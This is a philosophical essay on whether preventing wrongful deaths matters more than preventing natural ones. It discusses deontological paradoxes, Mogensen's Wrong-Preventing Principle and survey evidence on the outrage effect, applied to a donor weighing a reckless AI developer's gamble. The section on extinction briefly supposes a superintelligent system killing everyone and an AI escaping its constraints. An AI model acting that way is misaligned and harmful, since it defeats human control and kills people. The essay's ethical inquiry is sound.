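### What a robust deontologist could give up

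Setiya's defence of constraints conflicts with the claim that it matters so much whether the rescue succeeds. He accepts that we should prefer even two random murders to One Killing to Prevent Five. He argues that if only a wrongful killing could save someone, her situation is already as bad as if she were certain to die. "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done", and killing another person only makes things worse. Chappell replies that this makes saving the five nearly worthless. Once Protagonist has killed, it would hardly matter whether five more people are murdered, which is a strange view for someone who supports constraints because killing is so terrible.

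Aron, a reader of Chappell's post, reached a similar position in a different way. Suppose that murdering someone, or trying to, is ten times as bad as being killed. Five Killings then scores minus 55, with minus 10 for each murderer and minus 1 for each death. One Killing to Prevent Five scores minus 61, because six people have now tried to kill someone but only one succeeded. Failed Prevention and Six Killings both score minus 66. The rescue makes a difference of only 5, while an ordinary murder makes a difference of 11, so the contradiction disappears. Chappell objected that, on these numbers, one unsuccessful attempted murder is worse than nine accidental deaths. He also pointed out that, on the same numbers, Protagonist should kill one person if that kept the other five from ever forming their murderous intentions, so the numbers don't support a constraint at all.

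Someone could instead deny that Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. In *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), Chappell notes that anyone who prefers five killings to one must think that killing someone as a means is a special kind of killing. Suppose it is as bad as six ordinary murders. Then Five Killings counts as five murders, One Killing to Prevent Five as six, Failed Prevention as eleven and Six Killings as six. These numbers are consistent, but they imply that killing someone in a failed attempt to save five lives is far worse than killing him for fun.

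Another reader, Angra, showed that the argument doesn't need this premise. Suppose Protagonist kills for fun and knows that his act will also prevent the five murders, but doesn't care. Every killer then has the same motive, so the contradiction follows without comparing good motives with bad ones. Angra thought this counted against Chappell, because the argument would also undermine the judgement that killing for fun is wrong. Chappell accepted both the simpler version and its result. He thinks the killing would be permissible because of the lives it saves, but the killer would be blameworthy for his motive, like a doctor who vaccinates patients because he enjoys hurting them.

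Angra's example also challenges the robust view. Six people want to kill for fun, and the sixth can succeed only if the other five fail. Chappell agreed that, intuitively, an impartial bystander should prefer that only the sixth succeed, but he could not immediately reconcile this with his sense that deontologists should oppose killing one person as a means of saving five. Perhaps bystanders object to using a person in Footbridge, rather than to wrongdoing in general. That would make the robust view less relevant to the donor, because the developer's gamble endangers the public without using anyone's death as a means.

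A more technical reply is to deny that the strengths of preferences fit on a single scale. The robust deontologist's ordering of the four outcomes is consistent, and the contradiction arises only because two outcomes in the middle of the ranking are further apart than the two at the ends. She could say that the objection to killing the sixth person counts while Protagonist can still refrain, but no longer counts once the victim is dead. This lets her care fully about both the constraint and the rescue. She then has to explain how the strength of a preference can depend on which outcomes she is comparing, which is odd but seems easier to accept than indifference to five murders.

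### When wrongful AI development does more good than harm

The paradox concerns wrongs with good outcomes, so it doesn't arise in the original donor example, where the public loses nothing if the donor stops the gamble. Quiet and robust deontologists both hope that the donor stops it. The constraint gives the quiet deontologist no extra reason, but she still has the ordinary reason to prevent 1,000 expected deaths, which is exactly as strong as her reason to prevent the outbreak. The robust deontologist also objects to the violation. If that objection can outweigh several lives in Footbridge, and if it covers risks as well as killings, it should easily give the donor stronger reason to stop the gamble than to prevent the outbreak.

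Suppose instead that the developer's system would lead to medicines that save 5,000 lives in expectation, and that the gamble is still wrong because the public never agreed to it. Stopping the gamble would now lead to 4,000 more expected deaths on balance. A quiet deontologist might refuse to work for the developer, but she should hope the developer goes ahead. She also has no reason to fund the AI project. A robust deontologist should still oppose the gamble.

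In this case the robust deontologist can avoid the paradox, because the deaths the gamble would cause are wrongful, while those the medicines would prevent are natural. If she thinks each wrongful death is worse than five natural ones, she can consistently prefer that nobody take the gamble, however much she hopes the medicines work once somebody has. Giving wrongful deaths extra weight makes no difference in Chappell's case, where the deaths on both sides are murders. But giving them this much weight would also require her to let five people die of a disease to prevent one wrongful killing.

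The robust deontologist can't use this escape if the gamble's benefit is preventing other gambles. Say five reckless rivals are each about to take a risk as bad as the developer's, and the developer takes its own risk to gain a lead that would make them give up. Its gamble carries 1,000 expected deaths and prevents 5,000, all of them wrongful. The robust deontologist must hope that the developer holds back. If it goes ahead anyway, the same chain of preferences implies that she cares less about whether the rivals give up than about one ordinary gamble, even though five gambles depend on it.

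These examples take the benefits as given, but a real donor could not. A quiet deontologist who distrusts a developer's forecast of 5,000 lives saved may have an ordinary reason to stop the developer, since the gamble may do more harm than good. Chappell accepts that even consequentialists should usually uphold rights in practice, because people are unreliable at calculating when to override them. He agrees that quiet deontologists could advocate deontology for similar reasons, but doubts that this would often justify opposing beneficial public policies.

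The paradox still leaves room for some ways of counting wrongs. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* allows for a bystander who wants as few rights violations as possible, whoever commits them, though Chappell knows of nobody who seriously defends this. Such a bystander prefers One Killing to Prevent Five over Five Killings, so the paradox's chain of reasoning does not apply to her. Portmore describes a similar aim as one part of a theory that accepts constraints. In that theory, each person should give priority to not breaking her own promises, but she should also want fewer broken promises overall. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, objects that consequentialists who count killing as a worse outcome than letting die lose what made their theory compelling. This objection does not affect a deontologist who counts outcomes this way only when she is a bystander, because her theory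 never had that appeal. She would hope that the developer's gamble stops its five rivals, and she could still have an extra reason to pay to stop a gamble that prevents nothing.

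## When the harm is equal, does it matter that one harm is someone's wrongdoing?

A deontologist who wants bystanders to have an extra reason to prevent wrongs can add one to the theory. Andreas Mogensen calls this the Wrong-Preventing Principle, which says that whenever an act is wrong, other people have some reason to prevent it beyond their reasons to spare its victims harm. He formulates the principle in his paper on optimific wrongs in order to reject it.

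If the principle is true, the donor has stronger reason to stop the developer's gamble than to prevent the equally deadly outbreak. How much stronger depends on b, the extra weight given to preventing a wrongful death. Preventing a death from disease counts as 1, and preventing a wrongful death counts as 1 + b. If b is 1, for example, preventing one wrongful death matters as much as preventing two deaths from disease. The AI project prevents 1,000 expected deaths, so it is worth 1,000 × (1 + b), and the disease project would have to prevent more deaths than that to be the better choice.

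This arithmetic assumes that reasons add up, which may not always be true. It is still useful because people give confident verdicts about many different cases, and we can check whether those verdicts are consistent by working out the bonus each one implies.

### The case for the principle

The main support for the principle is intuitive. It is natural to think, in the abstract, that there is some reason to stop people from acting wrongly, and the onlooker in Footbridge seems to have a strong one. Philosophers have mostly said this in passing. Segev quotes Larry Alexander, who presumes that a bystander has a reason to dissuade someone from using another person as a means, and to threaten the would-be wrongdoer with punishment. Segev also cites Thomson's view that if an act violates a constraint on intentional killing, we should not want anyone else to perform it.

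Larry Temkin's explanation is that wrongdoing makes an outcome worse, apart from any harm it does. If he is right, anyone with a reason to make the world better has an extra reason to stop the gamble.

Temkin's claim needs a separate account of what makes acts wrong. If the outcome of a push is bad only because the push is wrong, the bad outcome can't explain why the push is wrong. The claim also causes trouble for deontologists if wrongness counts for a lot. If the wrongness of pushing the man off the bridge is worse than the loss of four lives, the net number the push saves, then the push does not have the best outcome. A consequentialist who agreed with Temkin would condemn it too, and deontologists could no longer use Footbridge as an example of a wrong act that has the best outcome.

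Segev points out that rejecting the principle has an unwelcome consequence for criminal law. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court rejected a defence of necessity and convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy so that they and a third man could eat him and survive. If there is no reason to prevent wrongs that do more good than harm, a criminal law that aims only at prevention should allow that defence. Courts could still punish such killers because they deserve it, but not to discourage others from doing the same. Someone who finds this unacceptable has some reason to believe the principle. However, judges might also refuse the defence because people in lifeboats are bad at judging when a killing is necessary, which is a reason unrelated to wrongness as such.

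### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen compares two situations in which a bystander can save one man, but only by letting five others die. In one, a variant of Footbridge, someone else is about to push the man and the bystander could stop the push. In the other, which is like Segev's Tracks, the man is already on the rails and the bystander could pull him clear.

It seems permissible to leave the man in Tracks where he is. You would be allowing his death, not causing it, and five people would live. If you let the push go ahead in Footbridge, you would also be allowing one death, and five people would live. The only difference is that the man on the bridge dies because someone wrongs him. Unless that fact gives you a further reason to intervene, you may let the push happen, even though you would not be permitted to push him yourself. Mogensen argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion has to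 accept the Wrong-Preventing Principle.

They would have to accept a very strong version of it. Stopping the push prevents one wrongful death, which counts 1 + b in its favor, but lets the trolley kill five people, which counts 5 against it. So you should stop the push only if b is greater than 4. In Tracks, where there is no wrong to prevent, one death is weighed against five, and you should leave the man where he is. Anyone who would intervene in Footbridge but not in Tracks, and who thinks wrongness alone explains the difference, must think that preventing one wrongful killing matters more than saving five people from accidents.

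Mogensen objects that the principle puts reducing the number of wrongs in the world above people's welfare. In his example, a charity can prevent either 100 murders or 500 deaths from malaria, which kills without wronging anyone. If b is just above 4, the principle implies that the charity ought to prevent the murders. It seems strange for a charity to care so much about reducing wrongdoing that it would let 400 more people die.

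He also objects that the principle gives no guidance when one wrong would prevent another. Suppose a gunman is about to kill the five with a single bomb, and the falling body of the man on the bridge would stop him. If you prevent the push, you prevent one wrongful act and allow another, so the extra reasons cancel out. If the extra reasons are counted by deaths rather than acts, five favour allowing the push and only one favours preventing it. Either way, the principle gives you no reason to save the man. But pushing him seems just as objectionable as before, and an onlooker who felt she had to protect him from the pusher would probably still feel that way. A general reason to prevent wrongs therefore doesn't explain her reaction.

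### Comparing a wrong with a misfortune directly

Footbridge is a complicated test because more people die if the onlooker intervenes. Segev's case Wrongdoing/Misfortune is simpler because the two harms are equal. Segev reports that intuitions about it are divided. Some people would rather prevent the wrongful injury than the accidental one, while others see no reason to prefer either.

In another version, you can either stop a push like the one in Footbridge or pull the man in Tracks off the rails, and five people will die either way. Segev again finds less support for stopping the push than in Footbridge itself. This is odd if the bonus is above 4, because stopping the push would then be worth more than five times as much as the other rescue, and the choice should be easy.

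Segev then makes the misfortune slightly worse. You can prevent a wrongdoer from making someone lose an arm, or prevent an accident in which someone else would lose an arm and a finger. He thinks you should prevent the accident. If losing the finger makes the injury 5 per cent worse, b must be below 0.05. McMahan's cliff case, where preventing the accident would also save a stranger's leg, also limits b, but less tightly, because a leg matters more than a finger.

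In the Practical Ethics blog post *Wrongdoing and the Harm it Causes*, Joseph Bowen borrows some other cases from McMahan. In one, 200 people of about the same age have a disease that will make them suffer for a day and then kill them. A hundred caught it by chance, and an "evil genius" poisoned the other hundred. There are only 100 doses of vaccine, which must all go to one group or the other. Bowen feels some pull towards saving the people who were poisoned. Any bonus for preventing wrongful harm, however small, would justify that choice.

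Bowen then changes the numbers so that the 100 victims of poisoning have one disease, 101 other people have a different disease by chance, and there are only enough resources to make a vaccine for one group. He would save the 101, but he is uneasy about this and asks, "can that much wrongdoing really be outweighed by 1 life?" Saving the poisoned group is worth 100 × (1 + b), and his choice requires this to be less than 101, so b must be below 0.01.

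His last case is about governments. A genocide is about to kill 10,000 people in one country, and a famine is about to kill 11,000 in another. The available resources could pay for either a military intervention to stop the genocide or enough aid to end the famine. Bowen stipulates that the dictator will not kill again and that there are no other dictators to deter. He concludes that, to be consistent, he should choose to end the famine, which requires b to be below 0.1.

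Bowen also considers adding the side effects back. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the dictator will later kill another 5,000 people, and that a second dictator might be encouraged to kill 10,000. Suppose also that the same money could save 100,000 people from the famine. Even if the second genocide were certain, intervention would prevent only 22,500 expected deaths, so justifying it would take a bonus of about 3.4. Few people would let 77,500 more people die because the smaller harm is wrongful. But anyone who explains their verdict in Footbridge by a bonus above 4 would have to, since they would count 22,500 killings as more than 112,500 deaths. Bowen ends by admitting that he still isn't sure what he thinks.

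### When the wrongdoer has already acted

In the vaccine cases, the evil genius has already poisoned his victims by the time the vaccines are ready, so a bystander can prevent only the deaths. The vaccines relieve the harm of a past wrong, which Segev distinguishes from preventing a wrongful act. Someone who accepts the Wrong-Preventing Principle could therefore save the 101 and still give a lot of extra weight to stopping a poisoner before he acts.

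McMahan suggests that a rescuer can still influence the wrong, because a poisoner whose victims get the vaccine has only attempted murder rather than committed it. A reader of the Practical Ethics post replied that nobody can make a wrong less serious after it has happened. He imagined two poisoners with the same thoughts and motives who do the same thing. One kills everyone he meant to kill, while the other fails because a "good genius" steps in. The reader accepted that the second outcome is better, but thought that the poisoners had behaved equally badly and deserved the same punishment.

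McMahan could agree that both men are equally bad and still say that they did not wrong their victims equally. A murder victim seems to have a greater complaint than someone who survived an attempt. If so, giving the vaccine to the poisoned group prevents part of a wrong, and only a matching share of the bonus counts. If half of the wrong was complete when the victims swallowed the poison, then choosing the 101 requires a full bonus below 0.02, not 0.01. But for Bowen's choice to be consistent with a bonus above 4, the part that a rescuer can still prevent would have to be less than a quarter of one per cent of the wrong. It would be simpler to say that the wrong was already complete and the vaccine prevents none of it.

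The genocide case doesn't have this problem, because the killings have not begun. That makes it a better guide to the donor's choice, but it also weakens Bowen's reason for choosing to end the famine. He appeals to consistency with the vaccine case, but someone who thinks wrongs matter more before they happen could consistently choose to save the 101 and prevent the genocide. The verdict that we should end the famine therefore has to be plausible by itself.

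### War and aid

Governments face choices like Bowen's. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to protect Kosovo's Albanians. In *Priorities of Global Justice*, Pogge (2001) asked: if it made sense to spend billions and endanger thousands of lives to rescue a million people from oppression, why would it not make more sense to spend similar sums on freeing many millions from life-threatening poverty, without endangering anyone?

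One possible reason to prioritize stopping genocide over preventing an equal number of deaths from poverty is that genocide is deliberate, while deaths from poverty are usually natural or unintended. Many philosophers dispute that description of poverty. Even if it is correct, the argument seems to rely on the ideas that doing harm is worse than allowing it and that intending harm is worse than merely foreseeing it. These ideas concern a person's own conduct, and it is not obvious that they bear on whom a rescuer should save.

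Peter Singer argues that if we could save many more victims of poverty than of genocide, we should save the victims of poverty. Even if intentional harm matters more, he thinks it doesn't matter enough to justify saving far fewer people. If "many more" means twice as many, his claim implies only that intentional harm matters less than twice as much as other harm (b is below 1).

Other philosophers, including Derek Parfit, go further and treat the type of threat as irrelevant to a rescuer, which makes b exactly 0. Victor Tadros thinks we should save people facing an intentional threat first when the numbers are equal, but otherwise save the greater number. McMahan is often grouped with those who see no difference, but Brownlee's account of him suggests a small bonus, since McMahan accepts that preventing serious wrongdoing prevents something impersonally bad.

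These positions are easy to confuse because they all favour saving 101 people who are ill by chance over 100 victims of poisoning. If threat type is irrelevant, you could toss a coin between 100 victims and 100 people who are ill by chance, whereas a tie-breaker or a small bonus would favour the victims. The tie-breaker and the bonus differ when the groups are larger. With b at 0.005, saving 1,000 victims is worth as much as preventing 1,005 natural deaths, so you should save them rather than 1,001 people who are ill by chance. A strict tie-breaker would favour the 1,001, and would even favour a million and one people who are ill by chance over a million victims, because it never lets wrongdoing outweigh an extra life.

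Another difference between war and aid is that an army that stops a genocide will probably kill some innocent people, while a government that pays for mosquito nets kills almost nobody. This difference is separate from the bonus, but it might influence someone who chooses to end the famine in Bowen's last case. She might think that b is 0.3, and that stopping the genocide would be better if a bribe could persuade the dictator to leave peacefully. Her choice shows that b is below 0.1 only if she would still choose to end the famine when both rescues are harmless.

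Some just war theorists think nearly any present-day war is unjust because of the good the government could do with the money instead. Others think this is true only when the government has a duty to relieve poverty and can't afford to do so while also fighting the war. Tadros agrees that humanitarian wars are typically wrong for this kind of reason, but he doesn't think we should condemn or deter them. It is often easier to persuade people to support a war against genocide than to pay for other humanitarian aid, so cancelling the war might not free any money for the poor. This difference in support could explain why governments respond more readily to wrongs than to misfortunes, but it doesn't justify giving extra weight to preventing wrongs.

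### Can one bonus fit all the verdicts?

The table shows what the main verdicts imply. The donor's AI project prevents 1,000 expected deaths, and the last column gives the number the disease project would have to prevent for the donor to have equal reason to fund either.

| Verdict | Deaths compared | Bonus implied | Donor's break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the push in Footbridge, but leave the man in Tracks | 1 wrongful, 5 natural | Above 4 | Above 5,000 |
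| Save the poisoned when numbers are equal | 100 wrongful, 100 natural | Above 0 | Above 1,000 |
| Save the 101 who are ill by chance | 100 wrongful, 101 natural | Below 0.01 | Below 1,010 |
| End the famine and not the genocide | 10,000 wrongful, 11,000 natural | Below 0.1 | Below 1,100 |

No single bonus can be both above 4 and below 0.1. The other three verdicts are consistent if b is between 0 and 0.01. Someone who shares all four must give one up or find a difference between the cases other than wrongness.

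The most promising difference is that the pusher uses a man's body as a brake. As Segev notes, an onlooker's reason to prevent an act might come from whatever makes the act wrong, such as using someone in this way, rather than from its wrongness. Such a reason could be very strong in Footbridge and absent from the developer's gamble, which uses nobody. But someone who thinks it is especially important to prevent people from being used as means would have to explain why being used is so much worse than being poisoned out of malice.

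Another option is to attach the bonus to wrongful acts instead of wrongful deaths. Suppose that preventing any serious wrong is worth w extra lives, however many people it kills. Intervening in Footbridge requires w to be above 4. If the genocide counts as one great wrong, choosing the famine only requires w to be below 1,000, so the two verdicts no longer conflict. The vaccine verdict would require w to be below 1 if the poisoning was a single act, but the poisoner has already acted, so the bonus may not apply. All four verdicts could then be right. The donor's bonus would be tiny, because five extra lives make little difference to a project that prevents 1,000 expected deaths.

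This makes the numbers consistent, but it implies that a genocide gives bystanders no more extra reason to intervene than one push off a bridge. A more believable view is that the extra reason grows with the number of victims, but less than proportionally. Nobody in this debate has worked out such a view, and anyone defending it would have to explain why the ten-thousandth murder gives others less extra reason to intervene than the first.

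The means of prevention may matter too. Segev thinks we seem to have stronger reason to talk the pusher out of it than to make it physically impossible for him to push, and that moral argument appeals to us more than threats of punishment do. He suspects this is partly because people value moral understanding for its own sake. If so, our reactions to some cases partly reflect the value we place on moral understanding, not just on preventing the wrong, and a bonus calculated from them will be too high.

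The reaction to Footbridge may also be less reliable than the others. The onlooker in that case can see one man in danger at close range, whereas the genocide and the famine are far away and described only by numbers. People who reject the principle can say that she is moved by sympathy for the man in front of her, and that she would feel less sure if she could see the five workmen's faces too. Researchers can use surveys to test whether the public shares these verdicts, but not to determine which verdict is correct.

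### Does a small bonus survive Mogensen's objections?

A bonus below 0.01 makes the malaria objection much less serious. If b is 0.005, a charity should prevent 200 murders instead of 200 deaths from malaria, but it should switch to malaria if it could prevent 202. It would never let more than about one extra person die for every 200 murders it prevented. Mogensen could reply that even one extra death is too many if the charity allows it just to reduce the amount of wrongdoing. With a million murders, the charity could let almost 5,000 extra people die. But the reply is less persuasive than at a bonus above 4, and someone who thinks murder is a terrible thing to suffer may be willing to accept the extra deaths.

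The objection is still strong against the principle as Mogensen states it, which covers every wrong act and not just killings. If other people have even a tiny extra reason to prevent each harmless lie or broken promise, and these reasons add up, then preventing enough lies would matter more than saving a child from malaria. A defender could say that the reasons don't add up, or that only serious wrongs count. Either change seems sensible, but the principle would then no longer apply to wrongness in general, and its defender would need to say which wrongs it covers and whether an AI developer's gamble is one of them.

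A strict tie-breaker avoids the malaria objection completely, since it never favors saving fewer lives, but it has little else to recommend it. If wrongdoing makes a death worse, it is hard to see why the wrongness of a million murders couldn't outweigh a single extra death, or even a mild headache. Exact ties are also rare in practice.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't help with the case in which one wrong prevents another, because the bonuses cancel out whatever their size. This is a serious problem for someone who uses the principle to explain why the onlooker should protect the man on the bridge. But someone who thinks the bonus is small doesn't use it that way, because she already accepts that one extra reason worth a hundredth of a life can't outweigh four deaths. She therefore thinks the onlooker may let the push happen in both the original case and the version with the gunman.

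So a small bonus can survive both objections, but only if we accept Mogensen's conclusion that we may allow other people to commit wrongs that produce the best outcome. With a small bonus, the donor would have a reason to fund the AI project when the two dangers are equal, but would lose it as soon as the outbreak threatened 1 per cent more people. Sinclair, who thinks that in key cases a better outcome doesn't justify letting the wrong happen, would need either a much larger bonus or another kind of reason. Mogensen also has an objection about machines, which matters most if an AI system causes the harm itself.

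### Is it worse for humans to cause extinction than for nature to?

The largest AI risks threaten everyone alive, and wrongness might seem to matter more when no one would survive. The main example in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) is a superintelligent system that kills everyone on Earth over a week, by means we could not understand. Torres doubts that this will happen, and uses the example to ask why extinction would be bad. The paper's categories suggest how different philosophers would compare human-caused extinction with natural extinction, though the paper doesn't make that comparison itself.

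Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state of there being no more people. According to equivalence views, which Torres mostly accepts, extinction is bad only because people suffer and die early while Going Extinct. If everyone freely chose to have no children, extinction would not be bad at all. These views seem to give bystanders no extra reason to prevent a wrongful extinction. If an asteroid and a reckless company would each kill eight billion people with equal suffering, the two extinctions would be equally bad.

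An equivalence theorist can still think that only one of the two harms is wrong. Some of these theorists are contractualists, who judge an act by whether it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject. A company can break such a rule, unlike an asteroid. This shows only that the company acts wrongly. We would still need the Wrong-Preventing Principle, or something like it, to show that others have more reason to stop the company than to deflect the asteroid.

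The cause could also affect how much people suffer. Torres argues that a catastrophe people know will end humanity could bring special despair, because nobody can comfort anyone else by saying it isn't the end of the world. Knowing that a few executives had caused it might add anger and a sense of betrayal. This added suffering would give everyone a stronger reason to prevent the human-caused disaster, but that extra reason would disappear if the end came without warning.

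Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is also bad, because of what would never exist, such as future happiness, art and scientific discoveries. The usual definition of an existential catastrophe reflects this concern. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, describes it as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war or an AI system that escapes its constraints could qualify, and an asteroid would destroy the same potential.

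On further-loss views, even a large bonus might hardly matter. Torres mentions Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live in the next 10 million years if humanity survives. Suppose b is 4 and a company kills all eight billion people now alive. The wrongness of their deaths would count for as much as another 32 billion deaths, which is less than 0.01% of the number of people who would never live. The bonus would matter more to someone who thinks failing to create people is much less bad than killing them. It would also grow if preventing people from existing could wrong them, but it is hard to see how a person who never exists could have a complaint.

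Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, for instance because life contains so much suffering. Most of them still oppose killing everybody. Torres cites David Benatar, who distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children. If a pro-extinctionist thinks ending all future suffering would outweigh the harm of even a violent extinction, then killing everyone would be an optimific wrong on the largest possible scale. If she would stop a company from doing it but would not deflect an asteroid that would have the same result, she is treating the company as Footbridge and the asteroid as Tracks. She then needs an extra reason to stop the company, strong enough to outweigh all the suffering that would follow if humanity survived.

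## Do people value preventing human-caused deaths more than natural ones?

Segev and Bowen tested the idea of a bonus mainly against their own reactions to imaginary cases. Psychologists and economists have tested related comparisons on thousands of other people. They often ask how much people would pay to deal with a problem, and vary whether humans or nature caused it. People tend to offer more when humans caused the problem. But they tend to give less to disaster victims when humans caused the disaster.

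### From a stated amount to a value per death

A person's willingness to pay for something is the most money she would give up to get it. Cleaner seas and a lower risk of an epidemic have no market price, so economists often use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for them. The method became controversial during the litigation over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. As Clive Spash recounts, a US government agency then asked an expert panel, with a Nobel laureate from each side of the case, to write rules for it. The panel's requirements included random samples, in-person interviews and yes-or-no questions.

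Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, and a vaccine programme would lower each resident's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, it would prevent one death. If residents would pay $65 each, together they would pay $6.5 million to prevent one death, without knowing whose. Economists call this amount the value per statistical life. Now suppose they would pay $78 each for an equal reduction in the risk that a reckless company kills them. That comes to $7.8 million per death, or 1.2 times as much. If wrongness alone explained the difference, the bonus, b, would be 0.2, and the donor's disease project would have to prevent 1,200 expected deaths to match the AI project.

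The $6.5 million figure is realistic. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, give it as the average of the best available estimates, many of which come from workplace risks. They think the right value for terrorism might be twice as high, because people may dread terrorism more than the dangers of a job and see it as more ambiguous, less voluntary and less controllable. Doubling the value would make b equal to 1, but none of these four features is the same as wrongness. Also, a worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay is putting a price on her own safety, whereas the donor is protecting other people.

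Dividing a stated amount by the number of deaths also assumes that people take the number into account. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, describe a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. On average, respondents said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The value per bird falls from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Kahneman and colleagues think respondents picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their answers express how they feel about that image.

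The same thing happens when the victims are human. In a British study they cite, tripling the number of road injuries prevented raised willingness to pay by only 29 per cent. Scope doesn't always have so little effect. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their baseline results were ambiguous. But a bonus measured by asking about ten deaths may not apply to 1,000.

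### The outrage effect

The best-known comparison of natural and human causes comes from Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*. In the summer of 1991 they recruited 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco and showed them short headlines about public problems, each followed by a proposed remedy. About half the visitors said how much they would contribute if asked on their tax form. For three of the problems, some visitors read that the cause was natural and others read that it was human.

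| Problem | Average offer, natural cause | Average offer, human cause | Ratio | Share offering anything (natural, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to dolphins | $6.35 | $18.85 | 2.97 | 44%, 68% |
| Skin cancer | $11.40 | $12.97 | 1.14 | 51%, 61% |
| Threat to Australian mammals | $8.35 | $8.49 | 1.02 | 46%, 55% |

People offered more on average when the cause was human, and the difference was statistically significant. But most of that difference came from the dolphins, and the cause explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in offers. When other visitors rated their support for government action on the same problems, the cause made no significant difference. Skin cancer is the only one of the three problems with human victims. The ratio for skin cancer would imply a bonus of about 0.14, but at most 115 people answered each version of a question, so a gap of $1.57 is weak evidence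 for such a precise figure.

Kahneman and Ritov call this the outrage effect. They and two colleagues had already seen it in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), which covered 16 threats to health or the environment. For example, respondents would pay more to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new epidemic disease. The effect was again significant but not large.

Later experiments found the same effect outside California. In the Netherlands, Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues found that people would pay significantly more to correct environmental problems when humans had caused them (*The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated wtp values*). Siegrist and Sütterlin found in four experiments that people judged the same bad outcome, such as a given number of dead birds, more harshly when humans were responsible (*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, 2014).

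The effect can disappear when researchers ask people how much compensation they would demand instead of how much they would pay. Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2004) did this with a Dutch sample in *Do Causes Of Environmental Problems Affect Hicksian Equivalent Surplus?* and concluded that people cared only about outcomes. Economists can treat both amounts as measures of what an improvement is worth to someone, so a human cause that made the improvement more valuable should have raised both. The results may differ because paying lets people show that they oppose what someone did, while accepting compensation does not.

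People may also exaggerate what they would pay for a good cause. In an experiment reported in *Self-image and valuation of moral goods*, participants said they would pay more towards a project of the conservation charity WWF than they did when real money was at stake, but there was no such gap for a restaurant voucher. The researchers attribute the gap to the pleasure of seeing oneself as a good person. If opposing a polluter adds to that pleasure, hypothetical questions could make the outrage effect look larger than it is.

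### Deaths from terrorism

The economist W. Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between preventing traffic deaths and preventing deaths from either terrorism or natural disasters. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster. Even people who faced little risk from terrorism did so.

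If "almost twice" is read as a bonus, b is just under 1. But respondents valued preventing deaths from terrorism and from traffic accidents about equally, even though most drivers who kill someone aren't murderers, as terrorists are. This may be partly because traffic is the greater danger to most respondents. Still, if traffic deaths are the baseline, Viscusi's respondents gave no bonus to preventing terrorism deaths and a large discount to preventing deaths from natural disasters.

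Viscusi's explanation partly fits this reading. He thinks the public suspects some disaster victims of moral hazard, which means taking greater risks because someone else will cover the losses, as when a person builds a house on a flood plain and expects the government to rebuild it. He also mentions that people dread terrorism and that its victims cannot control the risk.

Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans, also using pairwise comparisons, and argues that their priorities reflect value judgements. He doubts that voters favour spending on counterterrorism over road safety because they think terrorists kill more Americans than motorists do. In his view, people think that some victims deserve more protection than others, and that government should intervene in some areas of life more than in others. The second judgement may have little to do with how bad a death is. Someone could think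 that the government is responsible for stopping terrorists and drivers are responsible for driving safely, but a private donor could not use that view to decide which deaths to prevent.

### Giving to the victims

*Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011), by contrast, found that people were less willing to donate when humans were partly to blame for a disaster. In its first study, 76 relatives of prospective students read about a storm that had flooded a tropical island and left its people facing famine. Half read that the island's dams were well built but the storm was exceptionally strong. The others read that the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the construction money. Willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 in the first group and 4.55 in the second. The participants may have worried that the same officials would steal their donations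 too, which would be a sensible reason to give less.

In the second study, 219 students answered questions about either the 2004 Asian tsunami or the conflict in Darfur. Students who saw a disaster as human-caused blamed its victims more, thought the victims had done less to help themselves, and were less willing to donate. The tsunami and Darfur differ in many other ways, so the third study used a fictitious famine, described as caused by either drought or armed conflict. Each of the 115 participants received six 50p coins and could put any of them in an envelope for the victims. On average they gave about four. Conflict reduced donations indirectly, by making participants blame the victims more, but Zagefka and colleagues don't report the average donation for each cause, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

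The last study kept the cause the same and varied the victims' behaviour. All 196 participants read that rebels had destroyed hundreds of African villages. Those who read that the villagers had supported another militia and joined in the conflict gave an average of £1.40 out of £3, while those who read that the villagers were impartial gave £1.74.

Zagefka and colleagues explain these results with the just-world hypothesis, according to which people want to believe the world is fair and so look for ways to blame those who suffer. Wars and corruption give people more opportunity to blame victims than earthquakes do, even if the victims did nothing wrong.

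### How both patterns could hold

The two sets of results may be compatible because stopping a culprit is different from helping his victims. People might pay extra to stop an oil company from polluting but feel no special duty to feed refugees from a war. This would match Segev's distinction between preventing a wrongful push and rescuing the victim afterward.

However, many of the remedies in the willingness-to-pay studies did not stop anyone from causing harm. One of Kahneman and Ritov's headlines reported that hunters had nearly wiped out several Australian mammal species, and the proposed remedy was to give the animals safe places to breed. The skin cancer money would have paid for medical check-ups. Respondents were helping victims in both cases, yet they offered slightly more when humans were to blame.

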